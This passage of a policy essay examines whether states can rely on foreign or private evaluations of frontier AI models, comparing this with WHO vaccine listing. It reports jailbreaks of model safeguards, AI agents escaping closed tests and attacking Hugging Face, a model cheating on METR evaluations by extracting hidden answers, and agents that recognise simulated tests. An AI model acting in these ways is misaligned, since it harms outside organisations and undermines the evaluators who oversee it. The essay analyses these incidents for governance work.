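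By May, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from many countries. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* connects the regulators' interest to the British finding.

Who actually used the British results is harder to establish:

| Authority | What it did | Evidence it used |
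| --- | --- | --- |
| US Treasury | Called in major banks | Not stated; the news story mentions no outside evaluation |
| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority, British Treasury | Held talks with the cyber security centre and planned a briefing for financial firms | Vulnerabilities that the model had brought to light |
| British government | Advised companies and regulators, together with the cyber security centre | Its own institute's tests, according to the minister in the Lords |
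| Financial Stability Board | Was due to hear from Anthropic | The developer's briefing; Digital Watch also mentions the British results |
| European Commission | Sought access for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Tests of its own, once it had the model |

Britain is the only clear case of a government acting on the institute's work, and the institute is Britain's own evaluator. The minister described the advice in an answer about both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, and she did not separate what the government did in April from what it did later. The cyber security centre and the institute also published joint guidance on preparing defences for frontier AI.

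Neither Reuters nor Digital Watch names a finance ministry or central bank outside Britain that cited the British results as its reason for acting. Some may have used the results privately, since governments share security information that never reaches the press. But on the public record, foreign authorities mostly went to the developer for information or asked for the model itself. The developer's own claim to have found thousands of flaws may have been reason enough to tell banks to patch their systems faster.

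### Five months of negotiation for the EU

The EU wanted access to Mythos itself. In April, CMS relayed Politico's reporting that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about the model. Anthropic gave the EU access months after the release, according to Bloomberg's account in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered in late May to give ENISA, the bloc's cybersecurity agency, access to its model. The two sides then argued for months about the type and extent of that access. US restrictions on foreign users, which began in June, complicated the talks. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access and was testing. By then the model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful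 model, months later*, 2026).

Anthropic had already replaced that version too, launching Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Commission's spokesperson said ENISA would not get it.

The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Its new legal powers had been in force for only 39 days, so it is too early to say that they failed. They may have helped at the end, or Anthropic may have had them in mind from the start. Still, the EU has a market of some 450 million people and the strictest AI law of the three governments in the table, and it waited about five months after the first announcement for a model that British testers had been able to examine in April. A small country with no such law would have had much less to bargain with.

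### The American order and directive of June 2026

On 2 June, the White House published an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. RUSI describes its main provision for developers as a voluntary preview, in which they can show certain models to the US government before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so a foreign government cannot work out whether a coming model falls under the order or whether its own testers will have to wait.

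A week later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for general use. The British institute had tested both before the launch. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by ...", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. As worded, the directive covered British government testers as well as ordinary customers.

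Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no other easy way to comply. A member of the Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes. A foreign ministry that adopted Fable 5 on the day of its release would have lost access three days later.

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. The government referred to technologies essential to national security and to a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic called it only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to a headline listed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Such a jailbreak would work for some dangerous requests but would not bypass the model's safeguards in general.

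According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, leading security industry figures asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls. They argued that other available models could also find and exploit flaws, and did not deny that the controlled models could.

Outsiders cannot settle this argument without the technical details. A claim made in the Lords gives some support to the government's concern. A member said that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but neither confirmed nor denied the rest. If the claim is right, Britain knew about the weakness, could not stop the launch, and then had no say when another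 government shut the model down.

The restrictions ended in stages. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to IT Pro, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed in doubt for longer, according to Bloomberg's account of the ENISA talks. The settlement also strengthened the US position in later releases, because Anthropic got the restrictions lifted partly by offering the US government earlier access.

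### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before launch, although comparable American organizations had received it. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. The Next Web said it had not verified the report, but the institute later gave strong support for it, writing in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

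The wording makes the decision look less like a dispute with Britain in particular. Every foreign body was in the same position, including ENISA.

Anthropic gave no public explanation, and it gave the institute none either, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. When asked about the report in Parliament, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also make people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

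On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

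That explanation does not fit easily with the Astra test. If the policy covered every frontier model, American officials must have either finished with Astra early enough for the British institute to test it before release or made an exception. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied. The September request also does not prove that the government was behind the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1.

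The press also differed on how firm the request was. Politico wrote that the White House had asked the companies to wait, while Bloomberg wrote that the administration had told them to. After the June directive, a company might reasonably have treated a request from the White House as an order.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the hold. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. On 12 October, Narayan announced that Britain would keep its early access and that the institute was already evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked closely with Washington and the developers to secure this. Asked whether the access would last, he said he was "very confident" about the latest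 models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Critics drew different lessons from the September decision. Any British AI strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years would be "unserious", said Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, because Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

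Mandatory testing would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but much less if its home government forbade it to share the model. The company would then have to break one country's law or leave the other's market, and an American company would probably leave. McBride's argument is stronger on this point, though the reversal in October shows that a friendly government can still regain access through negotiation.

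The risk extends to any country that uses Britain's published results. Such a country has no agreement with Anthropic and takes no part in the talks with Washington. If the British institute loses access to a model, that country loses the evaluation too, and may not find out until a newspaper reports it.

### Access and enforcement since October

Private evaluators are another possible source of evidence. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, an American non-profit organization that tests advanced models, roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* sets out the company's three levels of outside evaluation:

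| Level | Access | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest (METR) | Close to an employee's | METR, though Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data |
| Middle | More information than at the lowest level | The evaluator |
| Lowest (SecureBio and others) | Narrow reviews | Anthropic, which must give permission |

METR can also disclose that it has removed something and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. For a government with no testers of its own, METR's reports may become the most detailed independent account of how Anthropic handles risk. Reviews from the lowest level need more caution, since the company could block publication of unfavourable ones. All of this access depends on Anthropic offering it. OpenAI has promised something similar, and both companies are among the six that signed a White House agreement on independent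 evaluations.

The EU has begun to use its legal powers. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that the office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The AI Act requires both for very capable models. The companies replied to the requests.

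The second round of questions concerned incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic during the summer, in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly closed tests and attacked other organizations. In the largest case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 6 November, the Commission asked the two companies how many such incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

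Developers must report such incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that they had done so. But she added that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A government that relied on the EU for warnings would have learned of those cases at least as late as the Commission did, as would one that relied on developers who had not noticed the incidents.

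In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission asked about the incidents in October, somewhat earlier than Virkkunen said, so there may have been more than one round of questions.

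The AI Act exempts some research activities, and these agents escaped during testing, so the Act may not cover the incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, the EU could oversee some of what developers do with a model before release. If it fails, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on the European market, when people in many other countries will already be using it.

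## Does the vaccine precedent support fast reliance in AI?

A government that wanted to treat frontier AI releases as most governments treated vaccines in 2021 would need an argument like this:

1. Reliance let states without the capacity for a review decide in days.
2. The shared assessments were sound enough to act on, and the errors were correctable.
3. AI evaluations answer the question that a relying state must decide.
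4. The state can act on the answer.
5. Urgency justifies accepting less evidence.
6. The outside reviewer is independent, has secure access to the model and shares its findings.

Therefore a state that cannot test a frontier model before it arrives should act quickly on the assessment of a body that can.

The argument is a reconstruction, and the judgments about its premises are inferences from the evidence unless attributed to a named work. The two premises about vaccines mostly hold. The four about AI hold for some decisions but not others, so the conclusion could be right about warning banks but wrong about declaring a model safe.

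### Premise 1: reliance let states decide in days

About 100 countries cleared the AstraZeneca vaccine within 15 days of its WHO listing, which supports this premise. Emergency standards and early data explain much of the speed in countries with strong regulators, but countries without reviewers could decide both quickly and carefully only by relying on the listing. Most governments, including some rich ones, have no reviewers for frontier AI.

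The timing is less favourable. Those 15 days began with WHO's listing, which came 47 days after Britain authorized the vaccine. People start using an online model on the day of its release, so an assessment that arrives that late is much less useful.

### Premise 2: the assessments were sound enough, and correctable

WHO suspended the supply of only one listed COVID-19 vaccine, Covaxin, and did so because of manufacturing faults rather than evidence that it had hurt anyone. The clotting syndrome was too rare for reviewers to find in the trials, but regulators detected it within months of the rollout and changed their advice on which age groups should get the affected vaccines.

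The short list of known problems counts as evidence that the assessments were sound, because regulators kept monitoring the vaccines and changed their advice as new data came in. The assessments were good enough compared with what most relying states could have done themselves.

An AI developer can withdraw an online model from every user within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, which is faster than any vaccine recall. But it can also change the model just as quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organizations often build on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. These organizations cannot freeze the version that passed the test. WHO at least required vaccine manufacturers to report changes to their products.

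### Premise 3: evaluations answer the state's question

A vaccine review ends in a benefit-risk judgement for a given population and use, whereas a capability test produces a narrower finding, for example that a model completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. To make a decision from that finding, somebody has to estimate several things the test doesn't measure: how many people would misuse the skill, whether they already have an equally good tool, how well the country's networks would withstand attacks, and what honest users would lose without the model.

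Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report a related argument by the researcher Righetti. If a model cannot do a dangerous task in a test, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do the task is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, and work backwards to practical tests.

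The same review quotes the UK's AI institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Evaluators have gained a lot of experience since then, but their results can still depend heavily on how they score a test.

#### One model, three estimates

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests.

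The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the interval around the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. The middle estimate is uncertain partly because METR has few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

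The scoring even changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A result of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

Vaccine trials have a milder form of this problem. CoronaVac's efficacy figures also varied with how each trial defined a case, but a health minister could still rely on its results for hospital admissions. METR, by contrast, did not regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement.

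The right way to score cheating also depends on the decision. A company that wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure. A bank that fears intruders might care most about the attempts METR marked as failures, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to the skill it fears. METR does not make this point, but the point follows from METR's examples.

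METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and that its abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based these judgments on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A state that relied on METR's conclusion would therefore be relying partly on OpenAI.

METR's report also explains that a cleaner result could be worse news. METR found the model's cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, because they were overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of this kind. If a later model showed far fewer of them, training might have made it better behaved or only better at escaping detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish these possibilities, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Vaccine trials do not have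 this problem, since a trial can miss a side effect but the vaccine does not behave differently because it is being tested.

#### What the institutes learned from testing together

The government institutes have examined their own methods in a series of joint exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes an early-2025 exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third and largest exercise, which involved eight countries and the European Commission. This third exercise tested AI agents, and its stated purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to grade the models.

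One part tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were innocent but involved private data, or contained a hidden instruction to steal it. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

The pass rate in those figures mixes safety with competence. A model failed a task if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused an innocent request or could not operate the tools it needed. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. A minister might therefore wrongly conclude from the pass rate that the larger model behaved dangerously about half the time.

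Poor skill in a language can also make a model look safer than it is. Canada's institute found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. It attributed this to the models' trouble following such instructions and using tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Several other problems affected the scores:

- **Judging:** Two further models graded the results, and people checked them. The graders disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Both missed that a request to move money out of stolen accounts was malicious.
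- **Realism:** Some agents gave signs of recognizing the simulation. One produced a fake identity for a social security application and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.
- **Repetition:** The published results for each model and language come from a single run.
- **Faulty tests:** In a separate cybersecurity part, a search for error messages found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task named a file wrongly, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

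The faulty tests probably made the models look less capable than they were, so a country relying on the results could underestimate the risk.

Some disagreements came from values rather than mistakes, and the testers could not always agree on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed this up with a joint evaluation of data leaks in ordinary use, where an agent may misjudge how sensitive the data are or who will see them. Privacy rules differ between countries, so a state that relies on such a result also accepts the testers' view of what counts as a leak.

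These exercises used limited budgets and public test material, so they understate what an institute can do when it concentrates on one model. A government also does not always need a benefit-risk judgement. If a trusted tester reports that a model can break into ordinary corporate networks, that is enough to justify telling companies to patch their systems. The finding also helps decide whether a ministry may use the model for a particular job, but it cannot show that the model is safe for the country.

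### Premise 4: the state can act on the answer

In 2021 a government that did nothing kept a vaccine out. With an online model, a government that does nothing usually lets it in. A borrowed assessment therefore has a different job in each case:

| | Vaccine | Online model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the government does nothing | It stays out | It is usually available | It is available |
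| What a favourable assessment allows | Admission to the country | Use in public bodies | Use in public bodies |
| What the state must do after an unfavourable one | Nothing | Block it or persuade the developer to limit it | Try to block something people can copy |
| Who can stop its use worldwide | No single body | The developer or its home government | Nobody |

Reliance suited vaccines because most states needed help approving them. A relying state that wanted to keep an AI model out would need help refusing it. It would also need a law, a way to enforce that law and enough market power to influence the developer. Most countries, unlike the EU, lack these.

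The default also determines who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti's approach, in which policymakers must show that a model is dangerous, with that of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The law had already settled this question for vaccines. When Brazil's states could not produce a Russian assessment of Sputnik V, its absence counted against the vaccine, which stayed out of the country. An AI model that is already online, by contrast, stays in use if nobody evaluates it.

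Governments do control their own purchases, which are a large part of the market. Inside public bodies, a new model goes unused by default, as a vaccine does. A tax office, for example, does not use one until somebody buys it and connects it to the office's data. The state can also set conditions on that use and enforce them. Regulated sectors such as banking and electricity are close to this, because a supervisor can tell firms what they may connect to their systems. The premise is therefore reasonable for procurement and supervision, but weak for a national ban.

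Restricted releases, such as Mythos Preview's, change the default again because the developer keeps the model from most users. A foreign government's problem is then how to get access to the model rather than how to block it. A reliance procedure cannot provide that access, but the government can still use a published evaluation to learn what to prepare for.

### Premise 5: urgency justifies accepting less evidence

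A simple rule shows when this is true. Suppose a state can act today on another body's assessment, with probability p of making a harmful error. Doing its own review first would take t days and lower that probability to q. Let H be the harm from an error and c the harm from each day of delay, both in the same unit.

Acting today has an expected cost of pH. Waiting has an expected cost of qH + ct. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if qH + ct is less than pH, which rearranges to:

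(p − q)H > ct

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier model. Suppose the review lowers the chance of error by one percentage point (p − q = 0.01), H = 2,000,000 and t = 60. The review is then worth 20,000. If each day of delay causes a loss of 1,000, the total loss is 60,000 and waiting is a mistake. If the daily loss is 100, the total is 6,000 and waiting is worthwhile. The two options break even at a daily loss of about 333.

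For most states in 2021 the rule favoured acting, both because people were dying every day and because a regulator with three reviewers would have learned little from two months with the dossier. If its review had lowered the chance of error by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would have been worth 2,000 in the example, less than the roughly 6,000 lost by waiting two months even at 100 a day.

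The difference in defaults has the same effect. If a state refuses a model that attackers abroad can still use, it prevents only part of the harm. If that part is a tenth, the review is again worth only 2,000.

A much larger H reverses the answer. If an error could cause a loss of 200 million, the same one-point improvement is worth 2 million, and waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is no more than about 33,000 a day. People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about H by more than a factor of 100. The rule cannot resolve that disagreement, and it is least useful for the worst possible harms, where nobody can estimate the probability or the damage with any confidence.

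#### Provisional acceptance

A state can also accept a model for limited uses while it continues its review, much as Brazil first admitted Sputnik V for 1% of each state's population. Suppose the limits expose the state to a tenth of the harm from an error that the review would catch, but preserve 80% of the benefits. The expected costs are then as follows, leaving out qH, which is the same for all three options:

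| Daily cost of delay | Accept fully now | Wait 60 days | Accept provisionally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 3,200 |

Provisional acceptance has the lowest expected loss in both rows, but only because the limits are assumed to remove much more of the harm than of the benefit. If they removed half of each, the expected loss would be halfway between those of accepting and waiting, so one of those options would always be at least as good. A vague instruction to use the model carefully would therefore do little good, because the limits have to exclude the uses that are both risky and dispensable.

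#### When delay does cost something

Delay in AI is most clearly harmful when it slows the search for flaws in one's own software, because each day a flaw remains, somebody else may find it. The US order of June 2026 reflects this concern. It sets up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and widens access to AI-based defensive tools for state and local authorities (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

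The harm from each day of delay may also grow. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said in May that models from China and elsewhere would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. If he was roughly right, a defender who waited two months lost a third of the head start.

Defensive use has its own risks, since an agent that searches a power company's software for flaws could damage the software or leak what it finds. But limits work well here. The company can run the agent on a copy of its software, cut off from the internet, and have engineers check every repair. This gives the company most of the benefit while exposing little of the live system. A two-month delay for a chatbot that helps officials draft letters, by contrast, would do little harm, so that decision isn't urgent.

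Urgency is easier to abuse in AI than it was in the pandemic. WHO's Director-General had to consult experts before declaring an emergency, and the urgency came from the spread of the virus. An AI developer chooses its own release date and can make any decision look urgent. On the other hand, a long review may be out of date before it ends. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after about 12 weeks, so a 60-day review begun at launch would have lasted for most of the model's time as the company's latest version.

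### Premise 6: the reviewer is independent, has secure access and shares its findings

OpenAI gave METR good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, providing the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought (the text the model generates while working towards an answer). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the same terms applied to its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

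METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the company's review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government that relied on the evaluation as it would on a WHO listing would be ignoring that warning. The access Anthropic gave METR in October, which let METR control publication, is a considerable improvement.

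Government reviewers are more independent of the companies, but not of their own state's interests. The US executive order directs the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That article does not mention foreign governments among those who may see the assessments.

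Görgen, writing about a leaked draft of the order, objects that intelligence agencies exist to protect the United States rather than users elsewhere, and that outsiders cannot read their evaluations. He still expects the agencies' standards to spread to people in São Paulo, Mumbai and Lagos whom nobody consulted. The signed order kept the classified testing, so his objection applies to it too.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that enough independent reviewers exist. Most people able to evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector. Academic researchers depend on the companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask.

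WHO was not fully open either, as its silence about Covaxin's faults showed. But it could refuse a listing, and it shared its reports with regulators that promised confidentiality, while no comparable arrangement exists for frontier models.

The need for secure access somewhat strengthens the case for reliance. A vaccine dossier can go to a hundred regulators with little danger, but a frontier model without its safeguards cannot, because a thief could steal it from any one of them. It is safer to give access to a few well-protected testers, who can tell other governments what the model can do and how sure they are, without sharing instructions for doing it. At present, some evaluations meet these conditions and others do not, so a relying state has to check the terms of each one.

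### Should frontier AI have drug-style approval?

WHO's emergency listing was an exception within an approval system. The requirements for a full licence were already known, so regulators could say how much less evidence they were accepting and what the manufacturer still had to provide. Most frontier AI releases have no such standard, so "less evidence" has no clear meaning for them. Several people have proposed creating a standard.

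In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he argued that a company cannot simply put a new drug on the market, but must do something like a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA. He said AI should face at least that requirement, and guessed that the situation might be only a year or two from becoming much worse.

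*Certified Safe* (2024) makes the most detailed case. The report begins with a disaster in the United States in 1937, when a company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a drug. The report argues that frontier AI is at a similar point because testing before release is voluntary.

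Its proposed system resembles the approval of aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to train any model that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the model had met them all. According to the report, this is feasible because few companies can afford to build such models and they all develop them in much the same way.

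*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests reaching a similar point in stages, starting with risk assessments and ending with regulators using independent tests to decide on releases. If the results were poor, regulators could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Some developers now want binding rules as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He bases this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration.

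Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Under his plan, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis wants the plan to cover Chinese models too, but does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit them.

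One objection is that nobody knows what standard a model should have to meet. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws sector by sector.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official who takes catastrophic risk seriously, describes what happens when a government starts licensing models before it has criteria. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and, it appeared, GPT-5.6. The author calls this effectively a licensing system, although the order rules out mandatory licensing. Officials had no standard for a safe release, so he expected them to refuse every request until they had one. A foreign government that relied on their decisions would have learned little more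 than that US officials were worried.

Other critics fear falling behind China. Sacks wanted to strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies, and President Trump postponed an earlier version of the order because it "could have been a blocker", as Görgen reports. That draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing, so it did not contain what Trump objected to.

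Görgen's own complaint is about calling the American process an FDA for AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had said that models should be released once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the FDA is a civilian agency that Congress created. It consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be taken to court, and secret testing by intelligence agencies has none of those features. This is a good argument against the label, but it doesn't count against building a real FDA for AI.

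The lack of reliable tests is the most serious difficulty, and *Certified Safe* lists it among its five challenges. A pass mark for time horizons would have been useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model could have passed or failed depending on how METR treated cheating. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that a company might use a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it. Harm can start before any release decision, as it did when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

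The history of drug approval offers a partial answer. The 1938 law covered only safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962, Congress added proof of effectiveness and extended the review period to 180 days. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the few dangers that testers can measure fairly well, such as breaking into networks, and add others as the tests improve.

The main benefit of such a system to a relying state would be a home regulator that is legally required to examine the model and can refuse it. WHO required such a regulator for every vaccine it listed. The state would still depend on that regulator to explain its decision. India had such a regulator when Brazil was considering Covaxin, but Brazil never received the regulator's assessment.

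## A fast reliance procedure for AI, worked through on one release

Before the next release, a country that cannot test frontier models can decide whose tests it will use, for which decisions and for how long, even though it has no say over how other countries license the models. WHO has had guidelines on this kind of preparation for vaccines since 2007, when it adopted *Guidelines on regulatory preparedness for human pandemic influenza vaccines*. Its 2024 guidelines for importing countries, *Guidelines on regulatory preparedness for the oversight of pandemic or other emergency use vaccines*, also cover emergencies caused by other viruses, such as new coronaviruses.

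A country would do the legal and administrative work before an emergency. WHO Academy's *Regulatory preparedness to authorize the use of pandemic vaccines in importing countries*, an online course, aims to help those countries make authorization decisions quickly and in a coordinated way. DIA Global Forum's *The Next Public Health Emergency* recommends that countries create the legal routes, agree on information sharing and prepare their guidance documents in advance, then rehearse with tabletop exercises. The same preparation would suit AI, though most of the content would have to change.

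### What to arrange before a release

The state first needs a list of accepted evaluators. The counterpart for vaccines is the WHO-Listed Authority scheme. *Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework* (Salvati, 2024) describes it as a transparent, evidence-based way for regulators to gain global recognition. AI evaluators have no such scheme, so a state would have to judge them by their published work. It should accept each evaluator only for particular subjects, because a team good at testing cyberattacks may know little about leaks of private data. It should also record which government could cut off each evaluator's access. The evaluators need not be regulators, because WHO's definition of reliance, which Azatyan (2022) quotes, also covers assessments by a "trusted institution".

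Relying states next make agreements to receive full findings. According to WHO's account of its process, it backed up the vaccine reports it shared by discussing them with countries one to one and sending its assessments of later changes. An AI institute could share its findings but should not share the model, and some findings would help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data and ways around safeguards, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A relying state could accept those limits, since it can warn its banks without knowing how to carry out the attack.

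Persuading an institute to sign is harder, because a national AI institute works for its own government, while WHO exists to serve its member states. Small states would do better to ask together, as African regulators did when they questioned WHO's assessors in joint sessions. A briefing call after each major report would take an afternoon of the institute's time.

The state should also fix the minimum contents of a report, much as WHO requires essential data before it will list a vaccine. An AI report should give at least:

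- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the tools, time and number of attempts the testers allowed
- how they scored the attempts, including any cheating
- what they did not test
- who could edit or block the report

Developers often give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Testing these models shows what someone who stole the model could do with it, but may overstate what an ordinary user could do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore want evaluators to separate a model's harmful capabilities from the risks that remain once its safeguards are on. WHO could refuse to review an incomplete dossier. A small state cannot make an institute redo its report, but it can decide in advance to rely on an incomplete report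 for fewer decisions.

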